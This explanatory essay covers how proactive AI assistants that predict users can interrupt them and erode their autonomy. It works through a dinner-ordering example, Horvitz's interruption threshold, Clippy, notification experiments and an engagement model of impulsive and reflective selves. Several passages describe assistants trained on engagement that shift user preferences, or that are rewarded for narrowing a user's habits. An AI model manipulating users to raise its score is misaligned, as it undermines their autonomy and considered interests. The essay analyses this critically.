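# How AI assistants that optimise for predicting their users can annoy them and weaken their autonomy

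## What predictive assistants do and what they are trained to predict

A predictive assistant is software that forecasts a person's needs, choices or reactions and uses the forecast to make suggestions or act. A simple example is a phone keyboard that suggests the next word. In 2026, several large technology companies released much more capable ones built on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. These assistants read a person's email and calendar, keep a memory of earlier conversations, and can order groceries or draft a reply.

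Many of them are also proactive, meaning that they speak or act without being asked. Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, object that people often apply the word to plain reminders and lists of recommendations, which work quite differently from software that anticipates a goal and acts on it. They point to a stricter meaning in organisational psychology, where proactive behaviour is self-initiated, looks ahead and aims to change a situation. An assistant that is proactive in this sense would, for example, predict how the user's evening will go and act to change it.

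Better predictions usually make an assistant better, but predictions can also improve while the user ends up worse off, with more interruptions, more help in following impulses, and fewer choices they would call their own. How this happens depends on what the software records and what its developers train it to predict.

### One request, from data to training data

Suppose that a woman who often works late tells her assistant to help with dinner on the days she gets home after eight.

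The assistant first needs data. It finds a calendar entry for a late meeting, two years of delivery receipts in her inbox, her location, and her earlier messages to it. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists similar sources for the company's assistant: email and calendars from Google, Microsoft or iCloud, files in Google Drive and, if the user chooses to share them, health and financial information.

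The software uses the data to build a user model, a stored description of the person. In many older systems, this model is a row of numbers that training adjusts until they reproduce past behaviour. An assistant based on a language model can also keep written notes ("allergic to nuts", "usually orders a burger after long meetings") and load them before each answer.

The assistant then combines the user model with the present circumstances to make a forecast, such as a 60% chance that the user orders food tonight and a 35% chance that she accepts a burger if the assistant offers one. Sometimes there is no explicit number, because the guess about what she would like is implicit in the text that the language model generates.

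An assistant needs a rule for deciding, based on its forecast, whether to do nothing, make a suggestion, ask for approval or act. For example, its developers might set it to suggest a meal whenever the chance that the user will accept is above 30%, and to place an order only after the user confirms it. The choice of such thresholds matters as much as the quality of the forecast.

The assistant logs her response. She may accept the order, edit it, swipe the notification away or switch notifications off. Some responses are hard to interpret. For example, she may ignore the message because she doesn't want a burger or because she is on her bicycle.

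The log has two possible uses. It can update her own user model, so that she sees fewer burgers next week. It can also help train the next version of the model, along with many other people's logs, and then her response affects what strangers receive. Companies are not always clear about which use they mean. Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026) says that users can steer their morning briefing with a thumbs up or down, but doesn't say whether those ratings also train the underlying model. Meta is clearer about its assistant, Muse. People can opt out of having their interactions train the company's models, which implies that training is the default.

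The log contains only the user's responses to what the assistant offered. If the assistant never suggests soup, there is no record of whether she would have accepted it.

### The prediction target

The prediction target is the recorded outcome that developers train a system to forecast, such as a click, a rating, the next action or a thumbs-up. The choice of target can determine what a user eats. In the table below, four targets lead to four different dinners for the same person on the same evening.

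| Prediction target | What the software records | Dinner it favours | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | Whether she opens the suggestion | A new ramen bar | The photograph is striking, though she rarely orders from places she does not know |
| Next action | What she does next | The usual burger | She ordered it on seven of her last ten late evenings |
| Rating | The stars she gives afterwards | An Italian restaurant across town | She gives it five stars on the two evenings a year when she goes |
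| Considered judgement | Nothing, unless someone asks her at a calm moment | The soup in her freezer | She is saving for a deposit and has decided to spend less on takeaways |

All four forecasts can be correct. A model that predicted her orders without a single error would still contain nothing about the soup.

The last row concerns her considered interests, meaning what a person would want for themselves after informed reflection rather than on impulse. These need not be prudent or healthy. If she looks at her bank statement, thinks the matter over and still wants the burger, then the burger serves her considered interests.

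Seven burgers in ten evenings are evidence of what she values, and perhaps better evidence than a resolution she made in January and has half forgotten. People also give the answers they think they ought to give. So developers cannot solve the problem simply by using stated plans instead of behaviour. The example suggests only that clicks, orders and ratings are each partial evidence of what she would want on reflection, and that a system that predicts one of them very well does not necessarily predict the others.

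Developers favour clicks and orders because they get millions of them at no extra cost. Both are part of what companies call engagement, meaning measured use of a product, which also includes replies, watch time and session length. Language models, by contrast, are first trained to predict the next fragment of a text. Developers then usually tune them with a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people will approve of.

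### Recommender systems

A recommender system is software that ranks items such as videos, posts or products for a person by their predicted response. Large ones commonly work in stages. A fast filter cuts an enormous catalogue down to some hundreds of candidates. A slower model then estimates, for each candidate, how likely the person is to respond in various ways, and a formula combines the estimates into one score. In a food delivery app the formula could be:

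score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(order)

P is a predicted probability, and the developers choose the weights w₁ and w₂. For example, the burger might have a 30% chance of a click and a 25% chance of an order, and the ramen 45% and 5%. With both weights at 1, the burger scores 0.55 and the ramen 0.50, so the burger ranks first. If the developers halve the weight on orders, the ramen ranks first, with 0.475 to the burger's 0.425. The predictions are the same, but the ranking changes because the developers have changed how much an order counts towards success.

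The app puts the highest-scoring items at the top of the screen and logs what the person does, and the developers retrain the model on the log. The dinner assistant works the same way, but it sends a notification instead of showing a list. Companies have optimised recommender systems on user behaviour for much longer than they have offered language-model assistants, so much of the evidence about harm comes from recommenders. People have also complained before about recommenders' effect on autonomy. Angwald, Areskoug and Said (2022), in *Prediction Accuracy and Autonomy*, surveyed research in psychology, design ethics and interaction design to examine how the objectives of recommender research can align with users' goals. They used YouTube's recommender as their case and proposed changes to its design, so they evidently think designers can reduce the conflict between those objectives and users'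 goals.

This evidence about recommenders applies to assistants only up to a point, because an assistant can act for the user as well as rank options. A poor ranking makes the woman scroll a little longer, but an assistant that orders the burger spends her money and takes away the moment when she might have remembered the soup.

### The products in late 2026

Google's Gemini app has an opt-in feature called Daily Brief. It gathers urgent items from Gmail and upcoming events from Calendar into a morning digest, orders them by the user's goals and suggests next steps. Google launched it in May 2026 for paying subscribers in the United States and made it free there in September (Li, 2026, *Gemini app makes Daily Brief free in the US*). Google removed an earlier, similar digest, Daily Hub, from its Pixel 10 phones after poor feedback from users (Android Authority, 2026, *Google turns Gemini into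 a proactive AI agent*).

Google's Gemini Spark runs in the cloud, even when the user's laptop is closed, and does recurring jobs such as checking card statements for new subscription fees. Google designed it to ask before taking "high-stakes" actions like spending money or sending emails. The status of a third feature, "Proactive Assistance", is less certain. Android Central's *Now, Gemini might get proactive with timely, personalized 'suggestions'* relayed a report that code in the Gemini app refers to this feature, which would use notifications and the contents of the screen to offer timely suggestions. Google's May announcement doesn't include a feature by that name.

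Meta released Muse in the United States in September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents it as an agent that makes unprompted suggestions and acts on details a person mentioned only once. It can turn a saved recipe video into a grocery list, suggest a menu for a dinner party, and account for friends' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations. In *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, Albergotti (2026) emphasises commands more, and likens Muse to a computer on Meta's servers that can control someone's email, calendar or health information when they tell it to.

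Pre-launch screenshots described in Digital Trends' *Meta's Muse agent is getting closer* show how one forecast leads to the next. Muse finds a permission slip for a school trip in a parent's email and fills it in. It then notices that the trip needs a chaperone, checks that the parent is free that day, and asks whether to sign them up. The parent had not asked for any of this. According to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*, Muse seeks approval before it sends an email or completes a purchase, but it can carry out "low-risk" tasks without approval. Meta also told Engadget that conversations do not go to its advertising systems, though shopping through Muse could "indirectly" influence the ads people see.

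OpenAI introduced its newest assistant, dots, in September 2026, having earlier tried a daily briefing called ChatGPT Pulse. Business Today's *OpenAI introduces Dots* reported that dots ran on GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, at launch and could learn preferences and adapt to feedback over time. In December, InfoCity's *OpenAI открыла доступ к ИИ-агентам Dots для подписчиков ChatGPT Plus* (2026) reported that OpenAI had opened dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide.

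OpenAI promises that dots will "find ways to help before you ask". In one of its examples, a television drops in price a few weeks after the user bought it, so the dot checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Dots AI agent* recounts an early tester's case, in which the dot detected a missing invoice, prepared it, and submitted it after the tester agreed. Dots can also order dinner. OpenAI reports that the updated version is less likely to ask for permission that the user has already given, although users still review every purchase. This update shifts the decision rule, which determines when a forecast leads to an action, somewhat from asking towards acting.

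Apple's assistant takes less initiative. Apple announced a rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, in June (Apple, 2026) and released it on 14 September. Siri AI searches a person's messages, emails and photos, answers questions about what is on the screen and takes actions inside apps, mostly when the user calls on it. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) reported that Apple used Google's Gemini models in the training. Apple initially withheld Siri AI from iPhones and iPads in the European Union and from all devices in China.

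Siri AI predicts its users when it drafts their emails, where they may not expect it. It imitates the punctuation and tone that the user typically adopts with that recipient, so someone who normally sends their manager short bullet points gets a draft in short bullet points. Apple states that its servers do not store personal data from requests or make it accessible to the company. If so, Apple cannot use what people ask Siri through those servers as training data.

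These are mostly the companies' own descriptions of how the products should behave, and they are detailed about approvals and privacy. But none of the four companies says in its announcements what its assistant is trained to predict. Readers can learn that Muse asks before it buys something, but not whether its training rewarded a quick yes or a choice the buyer was still happy with a month later.

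### Four ways in which better prediction can fail the user

Autonomy is a person's capacity to form, revise and act on aims they endorse. Delegation need not reduce autonomy, because someone who hands over their invoices so they can spend the evening painting is acting on their own aim. Philosophers disagree about what endorsement requires, but this definition is enough to distinguish four problems, each of which the dinner assistant can illustrate.

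The assistant may correctly predict that the woman will want a burger but send the notification while she is presenting to a client. A more accurate prediction of what she wants to eat would not show whether she wants to be notified then, or at all.

Training the assistant to predict the wrong thing is a separate fault, which perfect timing would not fix. If developers train it on orders, it offers the burger more reliably as its accuracy improves. Her decision to save money doesn't affect the forecast until she orders differently, and meanwhile the assistant makes the burger easier to order.

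Suggestions also change people. After a winter of burger notifications, she may stop looking at other restaurants and come to like burgers more. This is a preference shift, a change in what a person wants that results from using a system. If the developers score the assistant only on her immediate response to each suggestion, the shift is also side-effect influence, a change in the user that a system causes although its training does not reward causing it. The assistant's measured accuracy may well rise over the same winter, partly because she has become easier to predict.

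Now suppose the developers score the assistant on how many suggestions she accepts over six months. If people with narrow, settled habits accept more, an assistant that narrows her habits scores higher, and training can select for that behaviour without anyone at the company intending it. This is incentivised influence, a change in the user that raises the system's score. The woman might end up with the same diet as she would if the narrowing were a side effect, but the developers would need a different fix. They may be able to remove a side effect by varying what the assistant suggests, but if the score rewards narrower habits, training will keep favouring them until the developers change the score.

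## When a correct prediction is still an unwanted interruption

Even when the dinner assistant correctly predicts that the woman wants a burger, a notification during her client presentation may disrupt her more than it helps. The same notification may not bother her at all if she is walking past the restaurant. So besides predicting what she wants, the assistant needs to estimate how much she gains from welcome help, how much she loses from unwelcome help, and what happens if it sends nothing.

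### A threshold for acting

In his 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz set out a rule that combines these estimates with a forecast. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the software can take the next step. His test case was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email program Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting or check their calendar. It could then open the calendar with a draft appointment, ask first, or do nothing.

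The rule is to act only when acting has a higher expected utility for the user than not acting. Utility here is a number for how good an outcome is for that person. There are four possible outcomes, because the user either wants the help or doesn't, and the assistant either acts or stays silent. For example, suppose that wanted help is worth 1, unwanted help costs 3, and silence is worth 0 in both cases. If p is the probability that the user wants the help, then:

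expected utility of acting = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−3) = 4p − 3

expected utility of silence = 0

Suppose a correct intervention brings one unit of benefit and a wrong one brings three units of harm. If p is the probability that the assistant's prediction is right, the expected net benefit of acting is 4p − 3, so acting is better than staying silent only when p is above 0.75. An assistant that is 70% sure should stay silent even though its prediction is probably right, because ten such interventions would bring, on average, seven units of benefit and nine of harm.

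The same derivation works for any four utilities. If "gain" is what wanted help adds compared with silence, and "loss" is what unwanted help takes away compared with silence, the threshold is:

p* = loss / (loss + gain)

In the example, the threshold is 3 / (3 + 1), or 0.75. Horvitz measured utilities from 0 to 1 instead of with negative numbers, which doesn't change the threshold. On his scale, unwanted help would score 0, silence 0.75 and wanted help 1.

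The example's 3-to-1 ratio of harm to benefit is invented, but it is not excessive. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) cites research in which programmers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from on-screen interruptions when they were fixing bugs, and 30 to 60 minutes when they were working on architecture or security. A suggestion that saves five minutes when it is welcome and wastes fifteen when it isn't has the same ratio as the example.

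The threshold should also depend on the circumstances. Horvitz pointed out that unwanted help does more harm when someone is concentrating on another task. If the harm from the burger notification is 9 during the presentation, the assistant needs to be 90% sure. A larger screen reduces the harm because the calendar window covers less of what the user is reading. A user in a hurry may lose more if the assistant stays silent, which lowers the threshold. Horvitz also measured how long people read an email before opening the scheduling tools themselves. They spent longer on longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with those.

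This calculation depends on calibrated probabilities, meaning that when the software puts the chance at 75%, the user wants the help about three times in four. It also depends on utilities that someone must choose. LookOut came with default values, and users could replace them or set the thresholds directly. A company could just as easily use its own revenue in place of the user's benefit, which would probably lower the threshold.

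### Accuracy when needs are rare

Unwanted interventions are hard to avoid because people do not need help most of the time. In a hypothetical example, an assistant could speak at 1,000 moments, and the user wants help at 50 of them. Its detector is right 90% of the time, both when the user wants help and when they don't. The assistant therefore speaks at 45 of the 50 moments when the user wants help, and at 95 of the other 950. The user wants 45 of these 140 interventions, or 32%.

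Over the 1,000 moments, the detector is 90% accurate. An assistant that never spoke would be 95% accurate, because it would be wrong only in the 50 moments when help was needed. With the values above, the detector scores 45 × 1 − 95 × 3 = −240, and the silent assistant scores zero. The table adds two more assistants.

| Assistant | Wanted interventions | Unwanted interventions | Missed needs | Accuracy | Score |
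|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detector | 45 | 95 | 5 | 90% | −240 |
| Never speaks | 0 | 0 | 50 | 95% | 0 |
| Catches every need, with some false alarms | 50 | 50 | 0 | 95% | −100 |
| Speaks rarely | 20 | 2 | 30 | 96.8% | +14 |

The assistant that catches every need is as accurate as the one that never speaks, but it leaves its user worse off. The only assistant that helps its user on balance misses 30 of the 50 needs. Accuracy counts a false alarm and a missed need as one error each, however much each affects the user, so it doesn't measure how much an assistant helps or annoys them.

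Even though the detector is 90% accurate, an alarm from it means only a 32% chance that the user wants help, so under Horvitz's rule the assistant should ignore it. To break even while still catching 45 needs, the detector could raise no more than 15 false alarms, so it would have to be right in over 98% of the moments when the user doesn't need help.

The same detector would do well where users often need help. If 500 of the 1,000 moments called for help, it would score 450 − 150 = 300. This may be one reason assistants impress people in demonstrations, where the presenter picks moments that call for help, but irritate them over an ordinary working day.

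### Lumière and Clippy

Horvitz had worked on the problem for several years before he published the rule. In 1993, he and others at Microsoft Research started Lumière, a project to infer what people needed from the way they used office software. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes early studies in which volunteers worked on tasks in the spreadsheet program Excel and believed that an experimental help system was tracking them. The advice actually came from experts in another room, who watched a copy of the screen and typed it.

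The experts could work out what people were trying to do, but they were typically unsure, and their bad guesses misled people. Volunteers took the advice seriously and tried the features it mentioned, even when these had nothing to do with the task. The experts took this as a sign that they had guessed right and pushed the volunteers further in the wrong direction. With practice, the experts became more cautious and phrased their advice conditionally ("if you are trying to do x, then..."). Software that learns from whether people follow its suggestions could make the same mistake, because following a suggestion is weak evidence that someone needed it.

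The researchers then built a prototype for Excel around a Bayesian network, a model that updates probabilities as evidence arrives. The evidence included searching through several menus, pausing after a burst of activity, and undoing a recent action. The prototype used it to estimate which of about 40 problems the user had. It separately estimated the probability that the user would like help at that moment, and offered unrequested advice only when that probability passed a threshold.

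Users set the threshold with a slider that Horvitz and colleagues called a "volume control". Advice appeared in a small window that closed with a brief apology if the user ignored it. The prototype did not offer help again until the most likely problem had changed.

Microsoft released a descendant of this work, the Office Assistant, with Office 97 in January 1997. Its default character was an animated paper clip named Clippit, now better known as Clippy. The product covered many more goals than the prototype, up to thousands in each application, but used less information about the user. It kept no lasting profile of them, did not estimate their expertise, and considered only their most recent actions. The Bayesian model ran only when the user asked for help.

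Horvitz explains in *Lumiere Project* that the unrequested tips came instead from a relatively simple set of rules that the Office team used to bring the character forward. The Lumière researchers had worried when they heard of this plan because they expected the tips to distract people. The released assistant interrupted people without first estimating whether they wanted an interruption, which was the part of the problem the researchers had addressed most carefully.

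Clippy was almost universally reviled, according to Fortune (2016), and Microsoft turned it off by default in 2001. Many users found its offers of help invasive and even creepy, according to Seattle Met's *The Twisted Life of Clippy*. People complained about more than its timing. Swartz's thesis *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, based partly on interviews with Word users and an experiment, found that reactions also depended on how the software labelled its assistant, whether it appeared as a character, and whether it told jokes or broke the rules of politeness. The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip* quotes Swartz calling Clippy "almost a textbook case" of bad design for such an agent.

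Horvitz reports that over 25,000 hours of usability studies went into Office 97, so lack of testing doesn't explain the failure. Perhaps people who find a tip charming in a laboratory come to hate it by the fiftieth time they see it. Clippy didn't weigh how disruptive an interruption would be, so it is poor evidence against proactive assistants that do. Its failure also doesn't prove that the Lumière design would have succeeded. Microsoft left the threshold and the slider out of Office 97, and the people who believed in these features had designed them.

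### Experiments with fewer notifications

Phone notifications offer better evidence about the harm of interruption, because a company can send different numbers of them to different users and compare the results. Meta's analysts did this on Facebook by sending some users only a few notifications. At first, those users were more satisfied but used Facebook less.

The analysts suspected that the satisfaction would eventually increase usage, so they kept the experiment running for a year. According to *Analytics at Meta* (2023), usage fell at first but slowly recovered, and by the end of the year people who received fewer notifications were using Facebook more.

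Yan's *Push Notifications* describes how notifications that work in the short run can hurt a company later. People who receive too many unwelcome ones turn them off, delete the app or stop looking, and the company then loses the channel for useful messages too. Yan calls most recommendation engines myopic, meaning they are optimised for the user's immediate response and not for later effects on the user. In the dinner example, a myopic assistant might gain three extra burger orders in March. If the woman mutes it in April, it cannot warn her in May that her train has been cancelled.

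Instagram used a model that predicted whether a person would click on a notification. Engineers at Meta (2022), which owns Instagram, replaced it with one that estimated how much the notification would change the person's chance of opening the app. For example, one user might have a 60% chance of opening the app after a notification and a 58% chance without it, while another has a 20% chance with it and a 5% chance without. The new model would favour the second user, because the notification raises their chance by 15 percentage points rather than 2. The click model would favour the first, who would probably have opened the app anyway. With the new model, Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement.

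Many of the notifications that Instagram dropped may well have been based on accurate predictions. The woman already typing "burger" into the delivery app, for example, is the easiest person to predict, but she also has the least use for a reminder.

Both results come from Meta and rely largely on measures of engagement. They are good evidence that a company can send fewer notifications without hurting its business, but weaker evidence that users were better off, because people who open Facebook more often without being prompted may still regret the time they spend there.

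### Assistants built on language models

Language models can give far better advice than Clippy could, but people still object to advice they haven't asked for. *Oops, Not Now* (Li, Maram and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant called PEARL in a puzzle game that teaches parallel programming, which involves coordinating several processes that run at once. PEARL used expert notes and other players' solutions to comment on the player's board. By default, it produced a message every time the player added a link, with no minimum interval between messages. Players could turn off these automatic messages in a sidebar.

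Ten people took part, all with at least an undergraduate degree in computer science. Each played one level with PEARL and another with a display of other players' solutions, which they had to interpret for themselves. Four of the ten listed PEARL's unrequested interruptions as a drawback, and at least five minimised or abandoned it during play. The average frustration score was 56.5 with PEARL and 43.2 with the display. One player complained that PEARL gave feedback after every change, even when the change was only half finished.

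The players rarely objected to the content of the messages. Several who disliked the interruptions valued the explanations when they asked for them, and two of the four who complained were also among the four who thought PEARL complemented the display well. Another complaint was that PEARL gave the answer before the player asked for it. In a puzzle, an unrequested correct hint can be worse than a wrong one, because the player wants to find the solution themselves and can ignore a bad hint.

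The study is small, and PEARL differed from the display in much more than timing. Some players found its answers generic, and one lost trust after a message referred to an item that was no longer on the board. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these causes. Still, sending a new message after every link is close to the worst case in the table above, where the assistant has many opportunities to speak but the user rarely needs it to.

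Studies of coding assistants suggest that better timing makes a considerable difference. Bui and Evangelopoulos summarise a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues with 65 participants, in which an assistant that used typing and error signals to decide when to interrupt had a 90% preference rate, compared with 47% for a version that was always present. They also describe a system by Al Awad and colleagues that delayed code suggestions and adjusted the delay using feedback. Acceptance rose from 4.9% to 18.6%, and wasted calls to the language model fell by 75% over two months.

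Even after this improvement, programmers rejected more than four in five suggestions. That may be tolerable when the suggestion is a line of code they can ignore by continuing to type. If acceptance is a fair sign of benefit, suggestions with an 18.6% acceptance rate are worth showing as long as each unwanted one does less than about 23% as much harm as a wanted one does good. At a 4.9% acceptance rate, the limit would be about 5%. Either limit would be harder to meet for an assistant that interrupts with a pop-up or a phone call.

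Bui and Evangelopoulos, of Google Labs, also compared five coding agents already in use, including products from Google, GitHub and Anthropic. They found no public documentation that any of them meaningfully estimated how disruptive an interruption would be or treated staying silent as an explicit choice. The companies may do more than they publish. But most of these agents run on a schedule or after a fixed trigger, such as a change to the code, whether or not the programmer is busy.

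Some researchers now build the cost into the objective itself. Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PASK*, define the goal of a proactive assistant as maximising:

J(π) = E [ Σ γᵗ × (help − λ × interruption cost) ]

Here π is the assistant's policy for deciding what to do, E is the average over what might happen, and the sum runs over successive moments t. The number λ sets how heavily intrusion counts against help, and γ makes later moments count for less. If each unwanted intervention has an intrusion score of 1 and λ is 3, a single moment gives the same values as the example at the start. Because the sum includes later moments, an ill-timed tip can also lower the total by leading the user to mute the assistant, which then can't give any later help.

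In PASK, a language model called IntentFlow reads a stream of text about what is going on. At each step it can stay silent, answer quickly from the current context, or consult its memory of the user and then either answer or stay silent. Xie and colleagues report that many other models were good at either helping or staying silent, but not both, and that targeted training substantially improved the ability to do both.

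The formula doesn't specify how to measure the interruption cost or how large λ should be. Setting Horvitz's utilities requires the same judgements, and one setting is unlikely to suit everyone. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the acceptable time for an interruption as a personal preference, like how much the assistant may do without confirmation. They trained an assistant on simulated people and then let it adapt to individual users from simple feedback. In a study with 34 human participants, reported satisfaction, trust and comfort increased as the assistant adapted over several sessions. But an assistant has to start before it has learned anything about its user, and Xuan and colleagues note that mistakes at this stage can be especially damaging to trust.

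### The course of ChatGPT Pulse

ChatGPT Pulse, OpenAI's first daily briefing, avoided much of the timing problem by delivering its results only once a day. It launched on 25 September 2025 as a preview for Pro subscribers. Each night ChatGPT did research based on the user's chats, memory and feedback, and in the morning it presented the results as a short series of cards. A card might suggest a quick dinner or a next step in triathlon training. It disappeared after a day unless the user saved it or asked about it.

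In *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would extend Pulse to the cheaper Plus plan and that it aimed to eventually offer it to everyone. It was also exploring ways to deliver work at the right moments throughout the day, such as just before a meeting.

In mid-2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire Pulse, which was still a preview for Pro subscribers, within 14 days. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse*, the company had learned that proactive features are most useful when they are personalised, lead to action and let the user steer them. OpenAI also reported strong engagement with tasks after it added them to Pulse, and concluded that people valued a dedicated place for proactive work.

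OpenAI directed users to scheduled tasks, which ChatGPT carries out at times the user sets. On the company's forum, the thread *What has ChatGPT Pulse done to help you?* reproduced a prompt from a member of the ChatGPT team for people who wanted to keep their briefing. It instructs ChatGPT to prepare four to six relevant items every morning at eight. ChatGPT still chooses the items, but the user now decides whether and when to get a briefing, and can rewrite the instructions.

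OpenAI did not mention annoyance or low use among its reasons for retiring Pulse, and it described proactive work as an important part of making ChatGPT more useful. A few months later it launched dots, which take more initiative than Pulse did, so it would be wrong to read the retirement as a second Clippy. The retirement does fit what OpenAI reported from a trial with college students before Pulse launched, which was that many of them began to find it useful once they started telling it what they wanted to see.

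### People who do not know what to ask for

An assistant that waits for requests also fails some of its users. When OpenAI launched Pulse, it argued that people who have to ask are limited by what they know to ask for, and always have to take the next step. One student had been discussing his holidays during a grant period in Taiwan. Pulse suggested that he plan them around the dates when train tickets go on sale, which he said he would never have looked for himself. Xie and colleagues add that people often cannot stop to type a question, for example during a live conversation, and that many find it hard to turn a vague need into a prompt.

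The PEARL study offers some support for this too. One player had solved a problem by intuition but did not know the term for what they had done, so they could not have asked about it. When PEARL mentioned mutexes, which let only one process use a resource at a time, the solution suddenly made sense.

Horvitz's rule can accommodate the objection, because it has a separate value for staying silent when the user needs help. The example set this value to zero, which is too high when the stakes are high. Suppose the assistant notices that the woman's passport will expire before her flight, and that silence would have a value of −11 on the same scale if she needed the warning. Speaking would then be worth 12 more than silence. The threshold falls to 3 / (3 + 12), or 20%, so the assistant should warn her even if it is probably mistaken. In the example with 1,000 moments, even the 90% detector would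 do better than silence if each missed need had a value below about −5.3.

The harm an assistant does by staying silent is hard to estimate, because the log records only what the assistant offered, and users who never received a warning may not know they missed anything. Developers who set the threshold for interrupting by counting dismissals will therefore tend to make an assistant too quiet. But a company that wants people to use its assistant more has a motive to exaggerate what they would miss without it.

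The people who most need unrequested help may not welcome it. One PEARL player said that not reaching out for help was part of their personality, and avoided both tools until time ran short. The same player was one of the four who complained about PEARL's interruptions.

Quieter forms of help may suit such a person better. In LookOut's manual mode, users could have a red check mark appear on a small icon whenever the software would otherwise have acted, and could point at the icon to see what the software proposed. The Lumière prototype recorded which problems came up during a session and recommended reading at the end. An unwanted check mark is only a small annoyance. If its harm is 0.25 instead of 3, and the benefit of wanted help is still 1, the assistant needs to be only 20% sure that help is wanted, rather than 75%, before offering it. However, the user may not look at the icon until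 the next morning, which is fine for a lesson on spreadsheets but too late for help with that evening's dinner.

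## Why predicting what people do can miss what they want

Even an assistant with perfect timing will keep offering the burger if its developers trained it on the woman's orders. The developers have assumed that she orders what she wants.

### Revealed preference

Economists use the term revealed preference for the assumption that when someone chooses one thing over another, she prefers it. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) identify two premises behind the version that traditional recommender systems use. The first is that all options can be ranked on a single scale of how much they benefit the person. The second is that she always chooses the available option that ranks highest. If both premises hold, a system that perfectly predicts her choices also predicts which options benefit her most.

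Economists have usually trusted people's choices more than their words, because people don't always do what they say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, but argue for making more use of what people say they want.

When developers choose a behaviour for a system to predict, they build in the assumption, often without stating it, that the behaviour shows what users want. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether the user would reply, retweet, or linger on a tweet for at least two minutes. Someone may linger because a tweet fascinates them or because it appals them, and the log records both in the same way. A thumbs-up for a chatbot's answer is a similar prediction target, because developers treat a recorded reaction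 as a sign that the user benefited.

### A user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a company that sincerely wants to make its platform's users happy, setting aside the possibility that it misreads them because doing so is profitable. The paper compares the company to a party host. A guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of chips may want more, or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl. A host who goes only by the nearly empty bowl will refill it. That would be fine if the bowl had held salad, but with chips it may make things worse for the guest.

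In the model, a user goes through a stream of items, such as posts or videos, and an impulsive self and a reflective self share control. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item, which appeals to it with probability p. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. If the item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay.

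The reflective self gets an average value v from each item while it is interested. After each item, it stays interested with probability q, and once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it. Each item also takes time the user could have spent on something else, and W is the value of that time.

A session therefore has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, the user gains v − W per item, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that, the user has had enough but can't leave until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs the user W. Together:

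expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9. The first phase lasts ten items on average and yields a gain of 0.5 per item, or 5 in total. The rest depends on how moreish the content is.

| Moreishness p | Items after interest has ended | Session length | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
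| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 (about 0.83) | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9, if she visited | 0, because she stays away | 0 |

The reflective self also decides whether to visit, and it can foresee how sessions tend to go. At p = 0.9, a visit would last 19 items and leave the user 4 units worse off, so she doesn't start.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If a platform can change only the moreishness of its content, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with a net value of zero. Sessions get longer as p rises until the user stops visiting, so they are longest at the value of p beyond which she would quit. Their formula for that value is 1 − W/((v − W)/(1 − q) + W), which in the example is 1 − 1/6, or 5/6, as in the table.

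The platform in the model can observe how long sessions last but not how much users value them. As p rises from 0 to 0.8, sessions become 40% longer, so the platform's engineers have good reason to think that users like the changes. If the engineers keep raising p, the users abruptly leave. Kleinberg and colleagues compare them to people who announce that they are deleting their accounts, who are often among the heaviest users.

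This platform already has good intentions, so better ones would not help. Its mistake is to assume that users are happier when their sessions are longer.

### When longer sessions are good for the user

If p is zero, the interpretation is reasonable, because a session then gets longer only when the content holds the reflective self's interest for longer, and the user gains from every extra item.

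Real content usually changes in several ways at once. Suppose a livelier style makes videos both more moreish and more valuable, so that v rises from 1.5 towards 2.5 as p rises from 0 towards 1. With q and W as before, the net value rises from 5 to a peak of about 9.7 when p is 0.68. Sessions grow from 10 items to about 12 over the same range, so engagement is a good guide up to that point. Beyond the peak, sessions keep growing, to about 24 items, while the net value falls to zero. Session length alone doesn't show where longer sessions stop being better for the user.

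The time people spend on something can also fail to match its value to them, even if they have no impulsive self. Suppose someone wants to learn how to fix a tap. A rambling video series (q = 0.9, v = 1.5) keeps them watching for ten videos on average, for a net value of 5. A concise series (q = 0.5, v = 5) takes two videos and has a net value of 8. A system trained to maximise viewing would pick the rambling series. An assistant could similarly get more replies by spreading one answer over several messages.

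In the model, maximising engagement harms users only if it leads the platform to show content that is more moreish, or that holds their interest longer but gives them less per item. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement is close to the best a platform can do for its users.

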